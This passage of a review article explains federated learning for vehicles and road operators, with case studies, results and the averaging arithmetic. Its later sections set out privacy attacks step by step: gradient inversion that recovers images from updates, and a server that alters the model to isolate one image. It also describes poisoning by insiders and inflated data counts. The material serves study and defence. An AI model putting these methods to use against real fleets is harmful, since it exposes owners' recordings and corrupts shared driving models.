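# Federated learning in road transport: what it protects and how participants can attack it

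## Why cars and road operators train models together without pooling their data

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate holders. Each holder trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a central server only the resulting changes to the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. The server combines these changes into a new shared model and sends it back to the holders. *Federated Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) traces the method to a Google team that proposed it in 2016 for mobile devices. Hospitals, factories and transport researchers have since adopted it.

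In road transport, the holders (the participants) may be private cars, commercial fleets, the companies and public bodies that run the roads, or roadside units, which are fixed radio stations that exchange data with passing vehicles. They might want to train several kinds of model together. Perception models identify features of the surroundings in camera images, such as a pedestrian, a stop sign or a wet surface. Path-planning models choose the course a vehicle will take. Connected vehicles also broadcast their position and speed to one another, and some models detect false broadcasts, so that a car doesn't brake for an obstacle that someone has invented. Traffic-forecasting models estimate how many vehicles will use a road in the next few minutes or hours.

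One car's experience is a poor basis for any of these. *FedTrident* (Liu and Papadimitratos, 2026) uses a camera model that classifies the road ahead as dry, wet, under water, icy, or covered in fresh or melted snow, so that the car can slow down before it gets there. Liu and Papadimitratos point out that a car training such a model alone would learn mostly from one kind of weather and one kind of road. Zhang and colleagues note in their 2023 survey that severe weather and holiday traffic are rare in anyone's records, and that hardly any of the data a car records comes with labels, the correct answers that most training needs. A single car may never receive a forged message, and so has no examples from which to learn what one looks like.

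Organisations have the same problem on a larger scale. A taxi firm knows where its own customers went, while a city holds data on its roads, and each would forecast traffic better with the other's records. *A Survey on Federated Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that most transport applications, when it was written, uploaded all their data to one powerful computer and trained the model there. Privacy, law and bandwidth are all reasons to avoid this, but they are not equally strong.

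### Privacy and the law

Tesla's case illustrates what can happen when a company pools camera recordings. Nine former employees told Reuters that groups of staff had shared customers' recordings on the company's internal messaging system between 2019 and 2022 (Stecklow, Cunningham and Jin, 2023, *Tesla workers shared sensitive images recorded by customer cars*). One recording showed a naked man walking up to a car, and another showed a Tesla hitting a child on a bicycle. Tesla told its customers that camera recordings "remain anonymous", but seven former employees said the software they used at work could show where a recording was made, which may well be the owner's home.

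These employees had access to the recordings through their work. Many were data labellers, who marked the pedestrians, street signs and garage doors in thousands of clips so that a perception model could learn from them. Running a pooled training set therefore routinely exposed the recordings to staff. Reuters obtained none of the shared images and could not establish how widespread the abuse was. Its reporters contacted more than 300 former employees, but only a little over a dozen agreed to answer questions. Some of those contacted had seen sharing only for legitimate work. A week after the story appeared, US senators Markey and Blumenthal (2023) wrote to Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, asking whether executives had known about the abuse and what they had done to stop it.

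Leaving the recordings in the cars would have kept them from labellers but not from the cars' owners, whose access federated learning does not change. The Dutch data protection authority had investigated a Tesla feature that filmed the area around parked cars, and objected that owners could watch passers-by who did not know a car was filming them. The authority held the owners legally responsible, and it imposed no fine after Tesla changed the feature.

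Further evidence, from 2026, comes from researchers at Northeastern University, who worked with the US nonprofit Consumer Reports to test 21 cars and 30 carmakers' phone apps. The tests ran from October 2024 to August 2025, according to Engadget's *Study finds many new cars share your data with third-party companies*. Help Net Security's *Some car apps are slipping owners’ data to big tech companies* describes the method most fully. The team connected each car that supported Wi-Fi to its own access point and logged the traffic while the car stood untouched, while people used its doors and menus, and while someone drove it on private roads. They also drove 11 electric cars into a shielded tent to see whether traffic would switch to Wi-Fi when the mobile signal disappeared.

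Nineteen of the 21 cars contacted at least one outside company, and 11 contacted a domain linked to advertising, tracking or analytics. The cars' traffic stayed encrypted, so the researchers learned where it went but not what it contained. Smalley (2026), in *Automakers routinely share personally identifiable connected-car data with third parties, report says*, describes the 19 cars as 19 manufacturers that disseminate customers' private data, which the encrypted traffic cannot establish. The researchers could decrypt the traffic they captured from the apps. Seven of the 30 apps sent personal data to advertising, tracking or analytics companies: vehicle identification numbers, email addresses, a phone number and locations. Four General Motors apps each sent the vehicle identification number to ten companies, and an owner cannot reset that number, unlike a phone's advertising identifier.

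The tests support only the premise that an owner cannot follow data once it has left the car. The privacy policies for the seven apps disclosed that the manufacturers might share data with third parties, but not which ones or why. All 14 manufacturers that replied to the researchers said the transfers matched their contracts with suppliers. This is a reason to prefer systems in which less data leaves the car, but federated learning would not have prevented any of these transfers. None of them involved camera images, and nothing suggests that the companies wanted the data to train driving models. The Tesla case is better evidence for keeping images in the car.

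Liu and Papadimitratos cite European, Californian and Chinese privacy laws as limits on gathering and transmitting personal data. Organisations also keep records separate because journey records reveal people's daily habits, and even the map of how an operator's sensors and junctions connect may be sensitive. Agencies and companies that would gain from each other's data therefore often don't exchange it.

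### One round of federated averaging

Federated training proceeds in rounds. The simplest and most common way to combine what participants send is to take the mean, which is called federated averaging. One round goes as follows.

1. The server picks some of the enrolled participants, often at random, and sends them the current model. Write *w* for the value of one of its parameters.
2. Each chosen participant trains its copy on its own data. It runs a small batch of images through the model, measures the error against the labels, and moves every parameter a small step in the direction that reduces the error. Then it takes the next batch. In the road-surface experiments a batch is 64 images and a car goes through its data three times, so a car with about 590 images takes some 30 steps.
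3. The participant sends the server its update, the difference between the parameters it ended with and those it started from. Write Δₖ for the update of participant *k*. (Many systems send the finished parameters instead. The server knows the starting point, so the result is the same.)
4. The server adds a weighted mean of the updates to the old model.

With *M* participants in the round, the new value is

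> w′ = w + q₁Δ₁ + q₂Δ₂ + … + qₘΔₘ

where the weights q add up to 1. Usually each weight is the participant's share of the data, so that qₖ = nₖ / (n₁ + … + nₘ), with nₖ the number of examples that participant *k* holds. The server then starts the next round from w′, and carries on until the model stops improving or the planned number of rounds is up.

Suppose the parameter stands at 0.500 and three cars take part.

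| Car | Images | Update | Weight | Weight × update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | +0.10 | 0.1 | +0.010 |
| B | 300 | −0.02 | 0.3 | −0.006 |
| C | 600 | +0.04 | 0.6 | +0.024 |

The contributions add up to +0.028, so the parameter moves to 0.528. Training a real model requires this sum for every parameter, and the model in the road-surface study has about 11 million.

This arithmetic has a weakness, because the server never sees the images and has to trust each car's count. If car A claims 9,100 images instead of 100, its weight rises from 0.1 to 0.91 and the parameter becomes 0.593, close to the value A's training alone would have given. Liu and Papadimitratos give every accepted update the same weight for this reason. The plain mean is 0.540 whatever counts the cars claim, but it gives a car with 100 images as much influence as a car with 600.

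### Uneven data

Car A's update may have moved the parameter much further than the others' because car A spent the month in snow while B and C drove on dry roads. Data is uneven when its mix differs between participants. This is normal in road transport, since where and when people drive determines what their cameras record. Uneven data is the reason for training together, because if every car had met every kind of road, none would need the others. It also makes the training harder. Each car takes many steps on its own data before the server averages the results, and over those steps the models in a snow-country car and a desert car become increasingly different. Their average may not suit either car.

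Uneven data across participants also makes attacks harder to detect. A dishonest update stands out only if the honest ones look alike. When honest updates differ widely, a server that discards outliers may lose the update from the only car that has driven on ice, but if it keeps them, it may be keeping an attacker's update.

Researchers usually create uneven data artificially. Liu and Papadimitratos divide one large collection of road photographs among 100 simulated cars, drawing each car's mix from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of generating random proportions. The mixes are identical when the distribution's parameter, α, is infinite, and become more uneven as α decreases. Their default is 1.0. This method is convenient and lets different teams compare results, but random draws don't capture the conditions that real cars share, such as when thousands of cars in one region meet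 the same snowfall in the same week.

### Who takes part, and how they connect

The word "participant" covers two different situations. In the first, which researchers call cross-device training, the participants are thousands of cars or more. Each has little data, a modest computer and a connection that comes and goes as the car moves between roadside units. The server therefore samples a fraction of the cars in each round and must allow for some dropping out or finishing late. The people running the system don't know most of the drivers.

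In the other situation, called cross-silo training, a handful of organisations train together, such as two taxi firms, a motorway operator and a city. They have data centres and permanent connections, can all take part in every round, and have probably signed contracts. In their 2024 survey, Zhang and colleagues explain the general method with organisations as the participants, although some of the schemes they review train among individual vehicles or drivers. Organisations are easier to hold accountable because everyone knows who the participants are, but a single bad participant has far more influence. Under a plain mean, one organisation among five supplies a fifth of the updates, while one car in ten thousand supplies so little that an attacker would have to control many cars to have real influence over the shared model.

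Organisations may also differ in what they measure, not only where. If one holds journeys and another holds sensor counts for the same streets, their records have different columns, so they cannot simply train copies of the same model. Vertical federated learning lets each party train on its own columns instead. The cars in the road-surface study all hold the same kind of record, a labelled photograph. This is the ordinary case, called horizontal federated learning.

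A central server makes it simple to average the updates, but it is also a single point of failure. Some traffic-forecasting proposals therefore replace it with a group of trusted computers that check the updates, agree on the result and record it in a blockchain, a shared ledger. The failure of one machine then does less damage, but participants still have to trust the group.

Cars can also train models together without a central server. Each car exchanges models with the vehicles it meets and averages what it receives with its own. For example, if a parameter is 0.60 in one car and 0.48 in the other, both cars set it to 0.54. No company has to run a server, and no single machine receives everyone's updates. However, each car now receives the individual models of strangers' cars, and no machine can compare a suspicious model with those of the whole fleet. Knowledge also spreads only as fast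 as cars meet, so what a car learns on an icy mountain road may take a long time to reach cars on the coast.

### Does it save bandwidth?

Zhang and colleagues list reduced communication as the first advantage of federated learning in their 2023 survey, arguing that participants share only model parameters and not large amounts of data. Liu and Papadimitratos also cite the bandwidth needed for raw images as a reason not to pool them. However, the figures in the road-surface study suggest that a model update need not be smaller than a photo collection.

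The study has 100 cars, 60 rounds and 20 cars in each round, which makes 1,200 turns at training, or 12 per car on average. The model, a widely used image classifier named ResNet-18, takes up about 43 MB. On each turn a car receives the model and returns one of the same size. Twelve turns at 86 MB come to about 1 GB per car. (The cars were simulations on one computer, so nothing crossed a mobile network, but these settings fix what would have crossed it.)

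The training set has 58,800 images, or 588 per car. Each image is 360 by 240 pixels with three bytes of colour per pixel, which is 259,200 bytes. Each car's images total about 150 MB uncompressed, and ordinary photo compression would shrink them considerably. Federated training moves nearly seven times as much data as uploading the uncompressed images. It still moves more than three times as much if we count only what the car sends, which matters because uploading is often slower than downloading on a mobile network.

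Federated training would send less data than pooling mainly if each car held more images. The amount it sends depends on the size of the model and the number of turns, and stays the same whether a car holds ten images or ten million, while pooling sends more with every image. With this model and schedule, the two are equal at about 4,000 uncompressed images per car. A camera that records 30 frames a second takes that many in little more than two minutes, but consecutive frames are almost identical, and nobody pooling data would ask for all of them. The comparison therefore depends on how many useful images a car holds, and that number may be modest for a road-surface classifier.

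Sharper images favour federated learning. At 1920 by 1080 pixels, the same 588 pictures would fill about 3.7 GB uncompressed, more than three times the amount of model data sent. A smaller model helps as well. The study also trains MobileNet-V3, a network for devices with little computing power, which takes up under 6 MB. Its traffic over 12 turns is about 140 MB, slightly less than the size of the images at the resolution used in the study. ResNet-34, a larger relative of ResNet-18, would need about 2 GB. Pooling also allows a company to collect the images once and train as many later models on them as it likes, whereas federated training has to send model data again for each new model.

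So bandwidth favors federated learning when cars hold a lot of useful data and the model is small, and otherwise counts against it. The related claim about delay is weaker still. Liu and Papadimitratos say that sending raw images increases response time for vehicles, but a car doesn't have to consult a distant server before reacting to a puddle. A model can run on board however it was trained, and ResNet-18 classifies an image in about 10 milliseconds on a small computer suitable for vehicles.

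### Whom the participants have to trust

The main remaining reason for keeping the images in the cars is privacy, which the law protects. But keeping them there means no one can check an update against the data that produced it, so everyone who uses the shared model depends on people and machines they cannot inspect.

Participants depend on the server, which chooses who takes part, averages their updates, and sends out the model that every vehicle will run. Because the server receives each car's update, a curious operator might try to work out from it what the car's camera recorded. Liu and Papadimitratos make the common but strong assumption that the server is honest and that no attacker can break into it or influence its random choice of cars.

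Vehicle networks have good ways to keep outsiders away, but other participants can also be a threat. In the system that Liu and Papadimitratos describe, every car enrols with an authority and receives pseudonym certificates, which are short-lived credentials that prove a vehicle is enrolled without showing which vehicle it is. The car sends its updates over an encrypted connection. These measures establish that an update comes from an enrolled car and wasn't altered on the way, but not that the car trained honestly. The main concern is therefore insiders, which are enrolled participants with valid credentials that are malicious or have been hacked. An insider may have joined to do harm and run altered training software from the first day, or it may be an ordinary car that later picked up malware. Liu and Papadimitratos assume that insiders make up less than half of the enrolled cars.

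Federated learning makes wrong labels harder to catch. Before a car can learn from a photograph of a wet road, a person or program has to label it, and in a federated system this happens inside the car, through driver feedback or annotation software. Pooled data can be mislabelled too. A former Tesla employee told Reuters that the contractors who first did this work would mark fire hydrants as pedestrians. But Tesla could look at the pictures, see that the work was poor, and move it to its own staff, who numbered more than 1,000 by 2021. The same kind of job and access also let employees pass around customers' recordings. A federated system stops employees from seeing into customers' garages, but it also leaves no one who could notice that a hydrant has the wrong label. The car trains the same way whether a driver carelessly confirms "dry" for a photograph of a wet road or an insider enters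 that label on purpose, and the server receives 11 million numbers without the photograph needed to check it.

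## What joint training achieves for perception and driving models

Joint training is worth the trust it requires only if the shared model is better than what each participant could build alone. A model trained on everyone's pooled data usually sets the upper limit, because it learns from every example directly. Most shared models perform somewhere between the two. *FedS2R* (2025), a method by Lian, Gómez and López for marking out the roads, cars and people in street images, produced a shared model that beat every participant's own. It came within 2 points of pooled training on a 100-point scale that measures how well the marked areas overlap the true ones. In *Federated Learning for Object Detection*, Jimenez-Gutierrez, Zuazua and colleagues (2026) found the same order for drones, with the shared model better than those trained alone but worse than the one trained on pooled data.

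### Cars of different generations

Carmakers face the further problem that cameras and computers differ between generations of their cars. The Swedish state research institute RISE and the driving-software company Zenseact study how cars can jointly learn to detect obstacles and other road users, and how to transfer what one generation has learned to the next. RISE's *Cars that learn from each other to detect road hazards* introduced the work in November 2026.

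Federated averaging can't combine an old model with a new one of a different shape, because the two networks have no matching parameters to average. A carmaker could collect new data and train a new model from scratch for every new platform, but RISE's *Knowledge Transfer and Federated Learning for Heterogeneous Object Detection Models*, an advertisement for a thesis project, calls retraining costly and slow. The project will look for a cheaper way using the Zenseact Open Dataset. According to Flower's *Federated Fleet Learning*, a fleet with a full set of sensors recorded the dataset over two years in 14 European countries.

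One candidate is distillation, which RISE's *DREAM* project is investigating for this purpose. A trained model, the teacher, processes a set of images, and a new model, the student, learns to imitate its output or its internal representation of each image. The two can have different architectures, since they only need to process the same images. If the cars' recordings must stay in the cars, those images have to come from elsewhere.

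### Distilling several organisations' models into one

*FedE2E* (Lian and López, 2026) uses distillation for end-to-end driving, in which one network turns camera images, the car's speed and a navigation command into steering, throttle and braking. The participants are organisations such as companies and research institutions. Each trains a model on its own recordings, uploads it once, and need not take part again. The server uses the uploaded models as teachers for a new one. All the models share one design, so the experiments don't test a change of car generation.

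Learning from several teachers at once is hard, because each developed its own way of representing a street. The server proceeds in three steps.

1. It adjusts each teacher to new surroundings. A network rescales its internal values using means and variances recorded during training, and these suit the town where it trained. The server runs its own images through each teacher and replaces those statistics, leaving all the learned parameters alone.
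2. It aligns the teachers' representations. For each teacher *k*, it looks for the rotation Rₖ (reflections are allowed too) that brings the teacher's representations Xₖ as close as possible to the student's, Xₛ, on the same images. That means minimising ‖XₖRₖ − Xₛ‖². A rotation keeps the distances between representations the same, so it preserves the distinctions the teacher has learned.
3. It blends the teachers, giving more weight to those that agree with the others, and trains the student to match the blend. It works out the weights separately for each small piece of the representation.

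The weight of teacher *i* in the blend is

> wᵢ = (1 − ρ)/K + ρpᵢ

where K is the number of teachers and pᵢ is the share that teacher *i* would get from agreement alone. Lian and López set ρ to 0.5 and use three teachers, so each keeps at least a sixth of the weight however much it disagrees. That protects a teacher that disagrees because it alone has driven in snow. It would also protect one whose owner had tampered with it, and Lian and López test only honest participants.

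Alignment contributes most to the combined model's score. Without it, the model scores 50.80 on the driving benchmark described below, barely more than the best teacher's 50.01. Leaving out the first step lowers the score by 3 points, and leaving out the agreement weights lowers it by 1.4.

The server needs its own driving data, with recorded steering, throttle and braking as well as images, because the student learns to reproduce those controls while it imitates the teachers. In the main experiment, the server holds 94,111 of the 373,501 samples, about a quarter. FedE2E therefore suits an organisation that already has many recordings and wants to add what others have learned.

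### How well the combined model drives

Lian and López tested the models in CARLA, a driving simulator, on the Bench2Drive benchmark's 220 routes. Each of the four organisations had training data from a different simulated town. The driving score combines the share of each route that the car covers with penalties for infractions, and the success rate is the percentage of routes it completes successfully.

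| Training | Driving score | Success rate | Average share of route covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model trained alone | 50.01 | 18.8% | 69.5% |
| Federated averaging, one upload | 7.05 | 0% | 8.5% |
| FedE2E, one upload | 55.85 | 24.7% | 71.5% |
| Federated averaging, five rounds | 58.54 | 25.0% | 78.2% |
| FedE2E, five rounds | 60.35 | 27.0% | 79.5% |
| Pooled data | 63.30 | 29.2% | 80.1% |

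One upload closes 44% of the gap between the best model trained alone and the one trained on pooled data, and five rounds close 78%. But none of these models drives well, and even the one trained on pooled data fails on seven routes out of ten.

Plain averaging after a single upload produces a car that hardly moves. Each organisation's model had gone through its own data 80 times before the only averaging step, and by then the four models differed too much for their average to be useful. Using five rounds of training and averaging fixes most of this problem. Averaging then scores within 2 points of FedE2E, and its score varies by about 1.4 points (one standard deviation) from run to run. Distillation therefore helps greatly when organisations will upload only once, but much less when they will keep training together. FedE2E's later rounds are ordinary federated averaging that starts from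 the distilled model. They don't improve every measure steadily, as the success rate drops to 21.2% in the second round before it recovers.

How much the server's owner gains depends on the data it already has. Lian and López repeated the one-upload experiment with each town's data on the server in turn. An organisation with only the weakest town's data would score 29.84 alone and 54.03 with the others' models. The organisation with the most data, which also has the best model, would improve from 50.01 to 54.12. It may well decide that 4 points are not worth giving its competitors a trained model, although its model is the one the others need most.

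A combined model can also lose a skill that one participant's model had. On routes that test giving way, the model from Town03 succeeds 63% of the time, FedE2E 47% and the pooled model 37%. FedE2E's figure is imprecise because it varies by 17 points between runs, but the pooled model's lower score suggests that the loss comes from mixing the towns and not from distillation. On emergency braking, the pooled model does best, as usual, at 33%, followed by FedE2E at 28% and the best model trained alone at 21%.

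### Why a small prediction error can mislead

Most earlier federated work on steering reported the average difference between a model's output and what the driver did in a recording. In this open-loop evaluation, every image comes from the recording, so a mistake doesn't affect later images. In closed-loop evaluation, the model's output moves a simulated car, and the next image shows the view from the car's new position.

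Suppose a model holds its heading half a degree too far to the right on a straight road. In an open-loop test, it makes the same half-degree error on every image, which looks excellent. In a closed-loop test at 20 metres per second, the car drifts about 17 centimetres sideways every second and is about 1.7 metres off course after ten seconds. The camera now shows a view that careful drivers rarely recorded, so the model has had little practice steering back, and its next decisions are likely to be worse.

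Averaging over a recording also hides rare failures. A model that drives correctly for an hour and then runs one red light has a very low mean error. And the test can penalise good driving, such as pulling out round a parked van a second later than the recorded driver did.

Lian and López name one earlier federated study that put its model in control of a simulated car, CRCHFL by Kou and colleagues. It compared selected scenes in two towns and gave no overall scores. The Bench2Drive results are therefore better evidence about driving than most, though simulated traffic and cameras are still much simpler than real ones. Results on attacks against path prediction also call for caution, because a small change in average error could mean a crash or have no effect on driving.

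Testing an object detector on recorded images is reasonable because the detector doesn't steer. But its score doesn't show how the car would respond if the detector missed a pedestrian.

### Which cars take part

What a shared model learns depends on where its participants drive. *Sense4FL* (2025) combines federated learning for object detection with crowdsensing, in which vehicles collect data on the road.

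The data split in *FedCKA* (2026) illustrates how much the choice of weighting can matter. It divides nuScenes, a public collection of annotated driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, among five participants by city, time of day and weather. The participant with clear days in Boston has 265 of the 700 training scenes, and the one with rainy nights in Singapore has 13. The usual weighting by amount of data gives the first 38% of the influence on the shared model and the second less than 2%. The model could then improve on average but hardly at all on rainy nights, when drivers probably need the most help.

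Equal weights would give the rainy-night participant 20% of the total weight, so its little more than four minutes of driving (each scene lasts about 20 seconds) would count as much as an hour and a half from Boston. Leaving that participant out would be no better, because it is the only one with rain at night. Dropping Singapore altogether would remove most of the motorcycles, because its training scenes contain on average three times as many as Boston's.

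Small participants are also hard to test. The rainy-night participant has only three validation scenes, totaling one minute of driving, and *FedCKA* warns that the results for this participant alone may be noisy. An overall score can therefore look reliable but provide almost no information about performance in the rarest conditions.

### What is in production, in trials and only simulated

In the clearest case of production use, the participants are data centres rather than cars. NVIDIA's *Federated Learning in Autonomous Vehicles Using Cross-Border Training* describes a system that had been running for more than a year, with two participants in different countries and a server in Japan. NVIDIA collects recordings for its driving software in many countries whose laws restrict sending them abroad. It also wants to avoid seeking regulatory approval for a separate model in each country.

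The two sites take turns training the model. The server collects the result from one site, and the other continues from there. NVIDIA chose this method because it has few participants with huge amounts of data, and because taking turns avoids conflicts between simultaneous updates. However, the server doesn't average updates, so honest updates can't dilute a faulty one. This risk is small when one company controls all the training, but it would be larger if competitors took turns this way.

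NVIDIA has released a dozen models trained with federated learning, for tasks such as finding traffic lights, predicting the paths of other road users and spotting barriers in car parks. Most performed as well as locally trained models or better. In one example, a model trained in the United States recognised a road sign only as a whole, while the joint model also read the two labels on it, 80 and 12. NVIDIA's account includes no accuracy figures or comparison with models trained on pooled data, and the company doesn't say which of the models run in customers' cars.

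Training could last days or weeks, and even in data centres, network outages of five to ten minutes made jobs fail without explanation until the developers added a way to recover.

Training inside cars is still at the research and trial stage. AI Sweden's *Federated Fleet Learning* describes a project with Volvo Cars and Zenseact that began in January 2023 with a budget of about 5.5 million kronor. AI Sweden calls the cars already sold an untapped source of data for Zenseact. The partners experimented with a development fleet, and one aim was to find out how much computing power and storage the next generation of cars would need for on-board training. *Enabling Federated Object Detection for Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (Cherukuri, Sha and Huang, 2025) also names the computing demands of training and running a detector as an obstacle to deployment.

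Object detectors also face a shortage of labels, whereas a driving model like FedE2E's can learn from the driver's own actions. A thesis project at Zenseact got promising results with labels generated on the vehicle and with methods that need few or no labels, according to AI Sweden's *Towards Federated Fleet Learning Leveraging Unannotated Data*. DREAM takes the second approach, and its plans include a testbed and real-world validation, according to *DREAM*, a page from Vinnova, the Swedish innovation agency that funds it. A smaller project, described in Vinnova's *DART2*, brings together RISE, Zenseact and the team behind NVIDIA's software until June 2027.

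The other road-vehicle experiments in this section only simulate the participants. In *Federated Foundation Models over Vehicular Networks* (2026), each of the 20 "vehicles" is one 20-second clip from a public dataset. These clips are enough to compare training methods, but not to show how a fleet would cope with months of changing weather, lost connections and cars that owners sell or scrap. *From Pilot to Production*, a conference paper on running federated learning across fleets, reports that most transport projects remain pilots and rarely reach production across a fleet.

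After a software update, Volvo's EX60, EX90 and ES90 can recognise a large animal on the road and send its position through the cloud to other Volvos approaching the same place, according to 4troxoi.gr's *Η Volvo θέλει έναν «φύλακα άγγελο» μέσα σε κάθε αυτοκίνητο*. This is data sharing rather than joint training, because the warning doesn't change the model that recognised the animal. Joint training carries a wider risk, since a poisoned update could change what every car in the fleet recognises, while a false warning would mislead drivers near one spot for a while.

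## Recovering street images and journeys from shared updates

Once a car has sent an update, its owner's privacy depends on what someone else could work out from it. Updates can reveal private information, though surveys of the field often treat them as safe. *Federated Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Chellapandi, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) credits the method with a "natural ability to preserve privacy" because vehicles send only model data. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) states that updates "do not reflect private or personal information about the users", but later catalogues attacks that extract such information. A short calculation shows why that statement, taken literally, is false.

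### How an update can contain an image

A linear layer, also called a fully connected layer, computes each of its outputs as a weighted sum of all its inputs plus a constant, the bias. With three inputs, one output is

> a = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b

To train the layer, the car computes a gradient, which gives how fast the error changes as each parameter changes. Suppose the error changes by d for each unit of change in a. A small change in w₁ changes a by x₁ times as much, so the gradient for w₁ is d × x₁. A small change in b changes a by the same amount, so the gradient for b is d. Dividing the gradient for w₁ by the gradient for b cancels d and leaves the input, x₁.

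If three pixels have brightness 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, and d is 0.3, the weight gradients are 0.06, 0.27 and 0.15, and the bias gradient is 0.3. Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient gives back the original brightnesses. The car sends the change in its parameters, not the gradient, but after a single training step the same division works, because the change is the gradient times a fixed step size, which cancels. *Inverting Gradients* (Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues, 2020) proved that an attacker can recover the input to such a layer whatever the rest of the network looks like, as long as the gradients are not all zero.

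When a batch contains two images, their gradients add up and the division returns a mixture.

| | d | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Image B | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Result of the division | | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

The result is three quarters image A and one quarter image B, in proportion to their values of d. Each output of the layer has its own values of d, so it gives a different mixture of the same images. In *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*, Bouros and Liavas (2026) use these mixtures to work out how many images the batch held and to narrow down what they looked like. Some earlier methods they cite recover whole batches exactly, but only if the layer has suitable dimensions and enough of its outputs are zero for each image.

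Camera models usually begin with convolutional layers rather than a linear layer. Convolutional layers slide the same small filters across the whole picture, so each weight's gradient adds up contributions from thousands of places and the division no longer isolates a pixel. Most image classifiers do end with a linear layer, where the division returns that layer's input, a summary of the picture in a few hundred numbers. The same layer's gradients usually reveal the label too, but recovering the pixels takes more work.

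### Searching for the image

Gradient inversion recovers an image's pixels by trial and error. An attacker who has the shared model and one car's update searches for an image that would have produced the same update. *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) introduced the method.

1. Start with random noise as the image and a random guess at its label.
2. Run them through the shared model and compute the gradient they would produce.
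3. Measure how far this gradient is from the car's.
4. Adjust the image and label slightly to reduce the distance, leaving the model alone, and return to step 2.

The attacker minimises ‖∇L(x′, y′) − ∇L(x, y)‖², where x and y are the true image and label, x′ and y′ are the attacker's guesses, and ∇L is the gradient of the error.

Zhu and colleagues recovered small pictures, including faces, almost pixel for pixel. They had made the task easier by using untrained networks with random parameters, replacing one standard component with a smoother one, and removing the steps that shrink the picture as it passes through the network.

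A year later, Geiping and colleagues recovered recognisable photographs from large, fully trained networks, a setting closer to practice. They did this by comparing only the direction of the two gradients, not their size, and penalising speckled images. Two pictures of fish came out clearly, but almost nothing of a black swan was recovered. Even when the gradient was averaged over 100 images, they could recover several of them. They assumed the attacker knew the labels, one of the strong assumptions that *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2021) later pointed out.

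### What gets in the attacker's way

With a larger batch, the attacker must reconstruct more images from a single gradient. In the road-surface study, a car trains on batches of 64 images and sends only the total change in its parameters after about 30 steps. An attacker would have to find about 590 images, and a way of grouping them into batches, that lead to the same final parameters when the whole local training is simulated. This makes the attack harder but doesn't rule it out, since Geiping and colleagues recovered images after several local steps.

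Many neural networks that process camera images also contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale the network's internal values to a standard mean and variance. In training mode, these layers use the mean and variance of the current batch, so the gradient depends on statistics of images the attacker doesn't have. *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* (2022) describes how errors in estimating these statistics accumulate during the attacker's search and spoil the reconstructed images. In inference mode, used for making predictions, the layers use fixed averages from earlier training, which makes the gradient easier to match.

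This obstacle is smaller if the car returns its stored averages along with its parameters. A common setting keeps 90% of the old average and adds 10% of the new batch's mean. If the server sent out an average of 0.50 and the car returns 0.53, the batch's mean must have been 10 × 0.53 − 9 × 0.50 = 0.80. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) used this subtraction to build a stronger attack than earlier ones, though the subtraction is exact only when the car takes a single training step.

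### The test on object detectors

Valadi and colleagues also tried their attack on three object detectors of different designs, YOLOv8-nano, RetinaNet and DETR. To their knowledge, nobody had attacked object detectors this way before. They gave the attacker almost every advantage, with one image per batch, one training step and the correct labels. The attack still failed on all three detectors when updates were computed in training mode, producing only noise or a faint overall colour. It recovered faint but visible structure only from YOLOv8-nano, and only when the update was computed in inference mode, which isn't how people train that detector.

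A failed attack may just mean that the search got stuck. The team therefore moved in small steps along a straight line from random noise to the true image. At each step, they checked whether moving towards the true image reduced the mismatch between gradients more than any of ten random moves of the same length. The table shows how often the best random move reduced it more.

| Detector | Training mode | Inference mode |
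|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8-nano | 97% | 0% |
| RetinaNet | 88% | 68% |
| DETR | 91% | 91% |

So in training mode, an attacker who starts from noise has almost no signal to guide the reconstruction. DETR's figures are the same in both modes because its normalisation does not change between them.

Small design choices can matter as much as a network's size. With 32-by-32-pixel images, the original ResNet-18 resisted the attack in training mode, but a variant that normalises before each convolution instead of after it did not. Of five modern classifiers tested on 224-by-224 images, only one leaked recognisable structure, and adding a second image to the batch stopped this. However, two of the five leaked badly once adapted to 32-by-32 images. A model that classifies small cut-outs of traffic signs may therefore be more exposed than one that detects pedestrians in a whole street scene, although recovering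 an image of a stop sign would not harm anyone's privacy.

This is the best evidence so far on the kind of model that driving cameras need, but it has gaps. The team ran the detectors on everyday photographs rather than recordings from cars, and tested each setting on a single image. YOLOv8-nano had random parameters. Five of the seven authors work for Scaleout Systems, which sells federated-learning software, although the team has published its code so others can check the attack.

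They also left out attackers who already know what the images tend to look like, arguing that the server in a privacy-sensitive system may lack such knowledge. That is plausible for medical scans but much less so for streets, since anyone can download large collections of street scenes and train an image generator on them. In a separate experiment on classifiers, they started the search from a noisy copy of the true image, which is a better hint than any generator could give. For the three models that resisted the attack, the result was only about as good as the hint. If detectors behave the same way, a generator would mostly fill the gaps with convincing street details that the car's camera never recorded.

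### When the server alters the model

All of these attacks assume an operator who runs the training as agreed and only studies the updates, which researchers call an "honest but curious" server. An operator who alters the model can extract much more. Bouros and Liavas describe attacks in which the server changes the model's structure or parameters so that single examples stand out in the update. In the two-image calculation above, this means making d zero for image B. The division then returns image A exactly, as it would in a batch of 64 if d were zero for the other 63 images.

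Participants can in principle defend themselves by inspecting the model they receive, and Valadi and colleagues cite research showing that such changes leave detectable traces. But car owners have no practical way to do this, and the software that could run the check normally comes from the carmaker, which may also run the server. A carmaker that controls the software on board could also simply have it upload the images. Federated learning therefore protects owners from the carmaker only as far as the company keeps its word or someone independent audits it.

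The technical protection matters more against others who might see the updates, such as a dishonest employee or an intruder who copies them from storage. In *SecureDrive-FL*, Gül, Tunuguntla and colleagues (2026) also include the outside cloud companies that typically run these servers for carmakers. Zhu and colleagues warn that if cars train without a server, any participant can try to recover its neighbours' data.

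### Journeys

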